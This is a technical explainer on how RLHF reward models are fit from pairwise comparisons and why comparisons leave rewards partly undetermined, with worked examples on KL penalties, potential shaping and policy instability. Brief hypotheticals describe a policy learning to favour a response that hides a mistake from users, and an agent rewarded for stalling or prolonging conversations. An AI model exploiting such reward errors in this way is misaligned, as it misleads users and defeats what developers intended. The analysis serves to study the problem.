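# Tie-breaking and identifiability in reward model learning for RLHF

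## How a reward model is learned from comparisons, and where ties arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system for tasks where people can recognise good output but cannot write down a formula for it. People look at pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives each output a score, and then train the system to produce output that scores well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

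RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and most later work on it concerns language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human comparisons of its responses and uses them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model favor responses with high scores. In this last step the language model is the policy, the rule that assigns each possible response a probability. As of 2026, RLHF is one stage of a longer training process. Developers use reinforcement learning with automatic checkers for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, and use RLHF mostly for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

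Many reward functions usually fit the same comparisons equally well, and some of them favour quite different responses. Training still selects one of them, and the policy depends on which one.

### Fitting rewards to comparisons

A small example shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Before reinforcement learning, the language model gives A with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.45 and C with probability 0.10. Annotators compare A with B many times and prefer A 73.1% of the time, but they never compare C with either A or B.

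To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that each will be chosen half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is chosen 73.1% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95.3%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

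That loss comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the observed comparisons are most probable. In practice one minimises the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

−log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

This is logistic regression on reward differences. For a single pair, if d is r(A) − r(B) and q is the share of comparisons that A wins, the average loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)). Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − q, so the minimum is at d = log(q / (1 − q)). For example, q = 0.731 gives d ≈ 1.

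The gap of 1 depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is plainly better. Under their model, the same 73.1% would imply a gap of about 1.13. The calculations below use the plain Bradley-Terry model and the gap of 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Only the gap between rewards matters, so one reward can serve as the zero point. Here we set r(B) = 0 and r(A) = 1.

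The reward of C, written c, does not appear in the loss. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), in the classical setting of a fixed list of items, the comparisons determine the scores up to a constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. No chain reaches C. A trained reward model still outputs a score for C, because the network is typically a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that returns a single number for any text. That score depends on how the model generalises from other text.

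### From the reward function to the policy

If the policy simply maximised the learned reward, it would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, including one whose score was a mistake. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, which serves as the reference policy. For each prompt the training objective is to find the policy π that maximises

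E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y that π generates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average under π of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price. A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty partly by the limits of the reward model, which is accurate only around the distribution of responses on which it trained.

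The problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the optimum.

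So training multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward. In the example, A and B start with equal probability. After training with β = 1, A is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as B, and with β = 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. These ratios are the same for every value of c, but the probability of C changes with c.

For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers either approach the optimum with reinforcement learning or use Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula and fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

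### The feasible set and regret

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalize the leftover freedom by treating each piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown true reward function. For instance, a Bradley-Terry win rate is a constraint satisfied by exactly those reward functions that predict that rate. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all the constraints, and the data and stated assumptions leave its members equally plausible. The reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would shrink this set to one member, and only partially identifiable if several would remain.

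If we assume that c lies between −2 and 3, the feasible set for the three responses consists of all reward functions with r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and c in that range. The reward gap between A and B comes from the win rate, but the limits on c are assumed, and more comparisons of A with B would not change them. The best response is A if c < 1 and C if c > 1. The reference policy produces C only one time in ten.

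The comparisons can easily omit C by chance. If a developer draws two responses to the prompt from the reference policy and sends that pair to annotators, there is an 81% chance that neither is C. Real prompts have vastly more than three possible responses, and nearly all of them are never compared. Coverage is the extent to which the compared responses include those the trained policy might produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) formalises it using the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. C's probability in the data is zero, so the ratio has no finite bound for any policy that ever produces C.

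How much the gap in the data matters depends on how the reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a yes-or-no test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome. The example fails this test when the use is choosing a best response, because c = 0 and c = 2 predict the same win rate of A over B but give different best responses. If there had been good reason to believe that c was below 1, the missing comparisons would not have affected that choice.

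Lazzati and Metelli object that the test ignores how much reward a wrong choice loses. They consider three actions and two candidate reward functions. The first candidate gives the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about which action is best, yet always taking the first action loses at most Δ, which may be tiny. They therefore measure regret, which is the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the learned policy. For the responses above, regret can be larger than the gap of 1 that the annotators established between A and B. A policy that always gives A has no regret if c is 1 or less, but a regret of 2 if c is 3. A policy that always gives C has no regret if c is 3, but a regret of 3 if c is −2.

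### Three things called ties

The ties here are between reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, such as those with c = 0 and c = 2. Something has to select one, and whatever does so is the tie-breaking rule, whether a developer designed it or it arose as a by-product of training. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods take an arbitrary member of the feasible set and then optimise it as if it were the true reward. They remark that the 2017 method in particular lets the optimisation algorithm "break the ties".

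Policies can also tie under a single reward function. If c is exactly 1, A and C have the same reward, so without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives A is exactly as good as one that always gives C or one that flips a coin between them. This is why Skalse and colleagues refer to the set of optimal policies. More information about the reward function would not break the tie, because the function is already fully known. If that function is correct, the choice between tied policies does not affect the true reward. Any positive β removes this sort of tie because the closed-form solution is unique. At c = 1, that solution keeps A and C in their reference proportion of 0.45 to 0.10.

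Some annotators answer "equal". Christiano and colleagues recorded that answer as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two fitted rewards together, and dropped the pair if the person could not compare the clips. For language models, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces the annotator to lean one way. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if people find some responses equal but the form doesn't let them say so, the learned reward misjudges how strongly they prefer one response to another. A recorded "equal" is also evidence about the two rewards, and it can narrow the feasible set. The value of c is open because nobody compared A with C. If annotators had compared them and called them equal, c would have been close to 1.

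### Why accuracy gives no warning

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are kept back from training. In the example, these are more comparisons of A with B. Every reward function in the feasible set predicts that A wins, is right 73.1% of the time, and has an average loss of 0.582. The test therefore can't distinguish a reward model with c = −2 from one with c = 3.

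They would differ in use. Suppose response C hides a mistake from the user and has a true reward of −2. If the trained reward model happens to score it at 3, reinforcement learning will make C more likely, and the measured reward will rise as it does. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that optimisation changes the distribution of responses. The new policy may favour responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, so good prediction on the old distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the new one.

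Reward models routinely score responses outside the comparisons that trained them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model with comparisons on 33,000 prompts, by Lambert's account, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score new responses from the policy. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by repeatedly sending people clips of the current policy's behaviour to compare, so that people could judge new behaviour after it appeared. If the comparisons are fixed and cover only A and B, nobody judges C, however often the policy produces it.

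## What comparisons leave undetermined even with unlimited data

With unlimited comparisons of A and B, the win rate would converge to its true value, which would determine the reward gap exactly. Other features of the reward function would remain undetermined no matter how many comparisons annotators made. Some of these features never affect the policy, but others, such as c, can determine it.

### One free constant per prompt

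The zero point of the scale, which the example set at r(B) = 0, belongs to the harmless kind. Take a reward function r and any function h(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + h(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + h(x) − r(x, y₂) − h(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Every dataset therefore has the same likelihood under r and r′. Since h can take a different value at each prompt, each prompt adds a constant that comparisons within prompts can never determine. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts, which leaves 33,000 such constants.

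The KL-penalised policy does not depend on these shifts either. In its closed-form solution, a shift of h(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(h(x)/β), and the factor cancels. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse for any finite list of scores that an exponential formula of this kind turns into probabilities. Adding numbers to the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged only if those numbers are all equal. Raising c while A and B stay fixed adds unequal numbers, so it always changes the policy.

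The per-prompt constants matter to anyone who compares scores across prompts. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 3, whatever its prompt, is relying on constants that the annotators' comparisons don't determine.

Statisticians remove the free constant by convention. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that they can do this by setting any weighted sum of the scores to zero, provided the weights do not add up to zero. For example, they can set r(B) = 0 or set the average score to zero. Requiring r(A) − r(B) = 0 would not work, because its weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. It would constrain the gap between the two scores, which is the only thing the annotators measured.

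### Comparisons have to connect the responses

A convention of this sort determines all the rewards only if the comparisons link all the responses together. The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that annotators compare. According to *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021), it is a classical result that the rewards are identifiable, up to the shared constant, if and only if this graph is connected. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952.

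Reward gaps add up along a path of compared pairs, so a path between two responses determines their gap even if nobody compared them directly. Suppose annotators also compared B with C and preferred B 88.1% of the time. That implies a gap of 2, so c = −2, and the model predicts that A would beat C 95.3% of the time. If no path connects two responses, the data leave their gap undetermined, because adding any number to all the rewards in one connected piece of the graph changes no compared gap. In the running example, the pieces are {A, B} and {C}, so there are two free constants. Setting r(B) = 0 fixes one, and the other is c.

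Even when two responses have been compared, a finite dataset may not yield a maximum likelihood estimate. If annotators have compared A with B ten times and A has won every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap maximises it. A maximum likelihood estimate exists exactly when the data contain the chains of wins described earlier, from every response to every other. In the Bradley-Terry model B has some chance of winning each time, so further comparisons of A with B will eventually include a win for B, but they will never connect C to the graph.

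A connected comparison graph can still be uninformative when data is limited. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* cites work by Chen that treats the graph as an electrical network and relates the error in the estimated gap between two items to the effective resistance between them. Resistance is higher across a single long chain of comparisons than across many parallel chains. With unlimited data, even the long chain would be enough to determine the gap.

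Assumptions about the form of the reward can substitute for missing comparisons between groups of responses. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with the same weights for every item. Such a model can remain identifiable on a disconnected graph, and the paper gives an example with four items in two separate pieces. Suppose the reward depended only on how many sources a response cites, and that A cites two, B one and C three. The gap of 1 between A and B would fix the value of a citation at 1, which makes c = 2. Now add a second feature, whether the response contains an error, and suppose that only C has one. The comparisons don't determine the weight on errors, so c is undetermined again. A neural reward model also shares its parameters across all responses, but it has so many that changing them can alter the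 reward for C while leaving the rewards for A and B unchanged.

### Rewards that accumulate over several steps

So far, each response has received a single score, but much of the theory concerns tasks in which reward arrives step by step, as in the Atari games and robot simulations of the 2017 work. The standard model of these tasks is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. The step earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a complete run of steps, and a fragment is a stretch of one. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Annotators compare trajectories or fragments, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies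 with returns in place of single scores. A language model that answers one prompt is the special case in which the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is one action.

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f that maps each reward function R to everything an unlimited supply of the data would show. For noisy comparisons, f(R) is the full list of win rates. The data cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same f(R), and grouping these together gives the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data and no further assumptions, the feasible set is the group that contains the true reward function.

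An application is also a function, g. For example, g(R) might be the set of optimal policies under R. Its partition groups together the reward functions that one could swap without affecting the result. The application tolerates the ambiguity of the data source if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Every group of f then fits inside a single group of g. This is the formal version of the test that the running example failed. It failed because choosing the best response splits one group of f at c = 1.

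Anything computed from f(R) is at least as ambiguous as f(R) itself, since two reward functions with the same f(R) give the same result. A new loss function or a larger network may select a different value of c, but it can't recover the true value from win rates that don't depend on c.

### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, the counterpart of the free constant is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and define

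R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The change moves reward between time steps. Suppose a task starts in s₀ and ends in s₂, and the agent can go there directly or through s₁. Let γ = 0.9, let Φ(s₁) = 10, and let Φ be zero elsewhere. The reward for the step from s₀ to s₁ rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the reward for the step from s₁ to s₂ falls by 10. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so its loss also comes to 9, and the return of the detour does not change.

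In general, the intermediate terms cancel, so the return of a whole trajectory changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its starting state. The return of an n-step fragment that ends in state sₙ changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so it can change even when the return of the whole trajectory does not. In the example, the return of the first step alone increases by 9.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. Potential shaping also describes what remains undetermined in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. If the expert chooses with a certain standard kind of randomness, the behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar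 (2002), and its restatement for reinforcement learning to Cao and colleagues (2021). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends such results from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones.

### What different kinds of comparison determine

Skalse and colleagues work out how much comparisons leave undetermined under five arrangements. In each, annotators compare every possible pair of the stated kind, and the learner knows γ. "Noisy" means choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level, and "noiseless" means the annotator always picks the higher return. A lottery is a probability distribution over whole trajectories, and the annotator judges it by its expected return. "Common-start shaping" is potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state.

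| What annotators compare | What stays undetermined | Can this change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, noisy | Rewards of impossible steps | No |
| Whole trajectories, noisy | Common-start shaping; rewards of unreachable steps | No |
| Fragments, noiseless | At least the positive scale and the rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, much more | In some environments |
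| Whole trajectories, noiseless | At least common-start shaping, the positive scale and the rewards of unreachable steps | In some environments |
| Lotteries, noiseless | Common-start shaping; positive scale; rewards of unreachable steps | No |

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the most about the reward. In the proof, the annotator chooses between a single step and an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the probability P of preferring the step is σ(R(s, a, s′)), and the reward is log(P / (1 − P)). This determines every reward exactly, with no free constant. The labelling task is hard to picture, though. In the 2017 experiments, people compared two clips of similar length and were never asked to compare a clip with an empty one. The paper leaves the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

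When only whole trajectories are compared, there is no empty fragment to fix the zero point for returns. Adding the same constant to every return therefore leaves the comparisons unchanged, and potential shaping adds such a constant when Φ is the same at every starting state.

The theorem also allows comparisons between trajectories that begin in different states, but language model annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. Shaping changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ(s₀), which cancels if both trajectories begin in s₀. Φ can therefore vary between starting states without affecting the comparisons. Because the starting states are the prompts, this is the function h(x) again, with h(x) = −Φ(x). Comparing responses to two different prompts would constrain the value of h at one prompt relative to the other, but the annotator would have to judge whether, say, a good recipe is better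 than a mediocre poem.

### Why noisy choices carry more information

Annotators who sometimes make mistakes supply more information than annotators who never do, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap between two responses. Annotators who never make mistakes would prefer A to B every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10. If they sometimes make mistakes and A wins 73.1% of the time, the gap is 1 under the Bradley-Terry model.

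Whether the size of a gap between rewards matters depends on the choices that the policy will face. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where it does. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or a win worth w. For any positive w, noiseless annotators who compare the three outcomes prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. The risky action is the better choice if w is 11, when it earns 0.5 on average, but the worse one if w is 9, when it earns −0.5. Both values fit the comparisons perfectly, even with unlimited data.

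The problem also arises in deterministic tasks. Knox and colleagues describe tasks of roughly this form, in which an agent can finish either in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −3 each. The two-step route is better because its rewards total −6, but noiseless comparisons of single steps show only that a −3 step is better than a −10 step. The comparisons would come out the same if each −3 were −8, but the two-step route would then total −16 and the one-step route would be better.

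In principle, noisy choices are enough to evaluate the gamble. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if w is 11, and about once in 8,100 if w is 9. Unlimited data would distinguish these rates, but a real dataset would probably contain no such choices. If every reward were ten times smaller, so that w was 1.1 or 0.9 and the loss was 1, annotators would pick the win over the safe outcome 75.0% or 71.1% of the time, and a few thousand comparisons would be enough to tell the two apart. Noise is therefore informative mainly about reward gaps small enough for annotators to disagree over.

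The argument also depends on noise that reveals the size of a gap, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many kinds do not. If an annotator picks the better outcome 90% of the time regardless of how much better it is, the choices reveal only which outcome is better. Mixtures of noise types are also difficult. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as the 2017 work assumed, they pick the safe outcome over the win about 5% of the time for both values of w, and the two rates differ by only about one in 10,000.

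Ordinary datasets fall far short of this ideal, in which annotators judge each pair many times. A single binary label shows which response an annotator preferred, but not how often annotators would prefer it. *ResponseRank* concludes that standard RLHF has to infer preference strength entirely from how the model generalises between comparisons. Where that happens, the size of a reward gap depends partly on the learner, even for responses that annotators did compare.

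Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of differences in return, even when annotators choose without noise. If an annotator chooses between the safe outcome and an even chance of winning or losing, their choice shows whether w is above or below 10. Enough such choices determine all returns up to a shared additive constant and a positive scale factor, which is the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern on choice under risk.

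### Harmless and harmful ambiguity in the same environment

Potential shaping is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. It also shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the better of two imperfect policies is still better after shaping. This matters because real training rarely finds the best policy. Shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged when training includes a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to the KL penalty.

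Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged when there is no KL penalty, but changes it when there is one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which in the running example took A from 2.7 to 7.4 times as likely as B. An unknown scale matters little to a developer who tunes β by watching how the policy behaves. A developer who takes β from another project would get a policy that moves either further from the reference than intended or not as far.

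The rewards for steps that cannot happen, or that no policy can reach, don't matter as long as those steps stay impossible or unreachable. Changes to the reward that preserve only the order of outcomes can be harmful, as in the earlier gamble example.

On this basis, Skalse and colleagues conclude that many data sources, including noisy comparisons, contain enough information to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The conclusion is correct under its assumptions, but it is little help in determining c. "Unlimited data" in these theorems means that annotators repeatedly compare every possible trajectory with every other. The reference policy produces response C one time in ten, so the theorems would require annotators to compare it, but in the example they never do.

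Comparing all possible responses is impossible for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. The theorems therefore describe the most that comparisons could determine. In practice, most of the ambiguity comes from possible responses that no annotator has seen. The theorems also assume that people's choices follow the specified choice model, and Skalse and colleagues consider this unlikely to hold exactly.

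### Using the reward function somewhere else

An ambiguity in the reward that is harmless in one environment can become harmful when the environment changes. The strongest result concerns rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose the data determine only the expected reward for each state and action, averaged over the possible next states. A learner can then raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another, provided the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that such changes can give the action any expected reward under different dynamics.

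To prove this, let p be the list of landing probabilities in training, q the list in deployment, and R the list of rewards for the landing states. Training fixes the sum of the products pᵢRᵢ, but the sum of the products qᵢRᵢ can still take any value if p and q differ. Setting each sum to a given value produces two linear equations in R. Since p and q each add up to 1 and are different, neither is a multiple of the other, so the equations have a common solution.

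This example is adapted from Skalse (2025), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that develops these results. A robot moves on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it lands to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for landing in any of the three squares on the right, −1 for any of the three on the left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, 1 for landing directly to the left and −2 for either diagonal on that side, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, both functions give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On a dry floor, where the robot lands exactly where it aims, the first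 function still rewards going right, but the second rewards going left.

The floors need not differ by much. Skalse measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows that if the dynamics differ at all, even for a single action in a single state, every group of indistinguishable reward functions contains pairs whose difference is arbitrarily close to 1. The data therefore permit bad candidates, but the result doesn't show how often a learner would pick one, which depends on how the learner breaks ties.

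Two conditions limit the theorem. It does not hold if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because there is then nothing to redistribute among landing states. A modeller can assume such a reward, but the assumption may be false. The theorem also applies only to data that depend on rewards solely through the long-run values of actions, such as expert demonstrations. An annotator who compares trajectories sees where each step landed, so unlimited noisy comparisons would distinguish the robot's two reward functions.

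Comparisons of trajectories do not determine the rewards of steps that were impossible or unreachable in training, and new dynamics can make those steps possible. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the reachable states are very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions over others. For a language model, a new kind of prompt is a new starting state, and the responses to it are steps that no training comparison included.

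Changing the discount factor also causes problems, because shaping cancels only at the γ for which it was designed. In the task with the optional detour, shaping added 9 to the first step and subtracted 10 from the second. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 9, so the two cancel. At γ = 0.8, the discounted loss is only 8, so the detour looks better than it is by 1. With Φ(s₁) = 1,000, it would look better by 100, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Because Φ is zero in the starting state in this example, even unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trajectories could not rule out this shaping.

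### When the comparisons do not identify the best policy

Knox and colleagues call a model of human preference identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They call the usual model the partial return model, since it assumes that people judge a segment only by the sum of the rewards inside it. This model is not identifiable in three cases, including noiseless choice, which is the source of the gamble above.

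Another failure occurs in tasks that can end early or late, and noise does not help there. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit, which it can do in two steps or in five. The returns are −2 and −5, so the short route is better. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the returns become 2 and 5, and the long route is better. If the agent can avoid the exit altogether, it now earns more by never leaving.

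Adding 2 to the reward at every step does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length. For two segments of n steps, it raises both reward totals by 2n, so the difference between them stays the same. A reward function that favors finishing the task can therefore produce the same win rates as one that favors stalling.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward, because that theorem allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including an empty one. Those comparisons reveal a constant added to every step. Comparing the two complete routes directly would also reveal it, since the short route is ahead by 3 before the change and the long route is ahead by 3 after it.

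Knox and colleagues report that this problem made the partial return model perform catastrophically in their experiments on grid tasks that can end early, unless they used a workaround. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every run to have the same length, which makes the constant harmless because each run receives it the same number of times. In ordinary RLHF for language models, the reward model gives one score to each complete response, so every response to a prompt receives the constant once. If a developer instead added up scores over a conversation whose length the assistant could influence, the constant would affect whether the assistant tried to prolong the conversation.

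The remaining identifiability failure arises when each segment is a single step and the discount factor γ is unknown. Suppose one action earns 1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and 2 on the next step. The delayed reward is worth 0.8 if γ is 0.4, which makes the first action better, and 1.8 if γ is 0.9, which makes the second better. Comparisons of single steps don't involve γ, so they fit both values equally well. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming γ is known.

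Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret. A segment's regret, as distinct from a learned policy's, is the expected return that its actions gave up compared with optimal actions. In the exit task, suppose one two-step segment heads toward the exit and another heads away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will prefer the segment heading toward the exit. If the reward for every step were +1 instead of −1, the regret model would predict the opposite preference, so under this model the constant step reward does affect the choices.

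The regret model provably passes the test in all three cases. Segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, and all others have more. The segments people rank highest therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and any reward function that fits the comparisons perfectly must have the same optimal actions. The proof does not require noise in the comparisons or a known discount factor.

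The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, and that they prefer a sound decision with an unlucky outcome to a poor one that happened to pay off. Some evidence suggests that people come closer to this than to summing rewards, as the partial return model assumes. Knox and colleagues collected choices from online workers about a simulated delivery vehicle on a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model did, and it led to policies that suited human preferences better. However, the task was small and deterministic, so the experiment did not test how people weigh luck against skill.

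For a language model that answers a single prompt, the choice between the two preference models makes no difference. They give identical predictions when both segments start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the task, as two complete responses to one prompt do. The regret model also relies on comparisons that include every segment, so it would leave c just as undetermined.

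## How the chosen reward function determines the policy

Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the three-response example switches from A to C as c passes 1. Raising c from −2 to 0.99 has no effect on the policy, but raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the response. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows more generally that small changes in the reward have small effects on the value of each action but can change which action is best.

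### Values change smoothly, best actions do not

In a task with several steps, the optimal value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, never differ by more than ε on any step. Their optimal values can then differ by at most ε from the current step, γε from the next, γ²ε from the one after, and so on. The sum of this series is ε/(1 − γ), which gives the bound

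max |Q*₁ − Q*₂| ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) · max |R₁ − R₂|.

Mathematicians call a map with such a bound Lipschitz continuous. With γ = 0.9, reward errors of up to 0.1 can cause value errors of up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the value errors can reach 10. If a whole response counts as one action, as in the example, there are no later steps, so the value error is no larger than the reward error.

The policy depends on which action has the highest value. If one action leads all the others by δ, changing each reward by at most ε can overturn that lead only if 2ε/(1 − γ) is at least δ, because the leader's value may fall while a rival's rises. At c = 0.9, A leads C by 0.1, so A remains best as long as no reward changes by 0.05 or more. When the number of states and actions is finite and every state has a single best action, a small enough change in the reward therefore does not change the best policy. Xu's continuity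 theorem also covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. It requires every state to have a single best action, both under the original reward function and under all those close to it.

When actions tie, however, even a tiny change in the reward function can change the set of best responses. The set is {A} at c = 0.999, {A, C} at c = 1, and {C} at c = 1.001. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change can remove actions from the set, but a small enough change cannot add an action that was clearly worse.

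It follows that any rule for choosing one of several tied actions must be unstable. Suppose the rule picks a₁ when a₁ and a₂ tie. Xu raises the optimal value of a₂ in that state by ε, leaves the other tied actions alone, and then works backwards to a reward function that produces the new values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the expectation over the next state s′. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet a₂ is now the only best action. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the policy switches after an arbitrarily small change in the reward.

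Randomising does not help, because if a policy divides its probability equally among m tied actions, the same nudge shifts (m − 1)/m of the total probability so that one action has all of it. That is half the probability for two tied actions and 90% for ten. Xu argues that ties are common in language, where many wordings can be equally good, and that they matter more there than in a game like Go, because the user of a language model reads the output itself, while a Go player only needs to win.

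However, a jump in the policy does not always lower the true reward. If every learned reward is within ε of the true one, the value bound limits the regret of the learned policy to 2ε/(1 − γ), even after a jump. Suppose the true value of c is 1 and the learned value moves from 0.99 to 1.01. The policy switches from A to C, and the true reward does not change. If the true value is −2, the same switch lowers the true reward from 1 to −2. This loss occurs because the learned reward was already wrong by about 3, and the comparisons of A with B could not reveal the error.

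### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The policy therefore no longer jumps at c = 1. The table shows how often it gives response C.

| c | No penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | Tied with A | 14.0% | 16.4% |
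| 2 | 100% | 30.6% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 55% | 91% |

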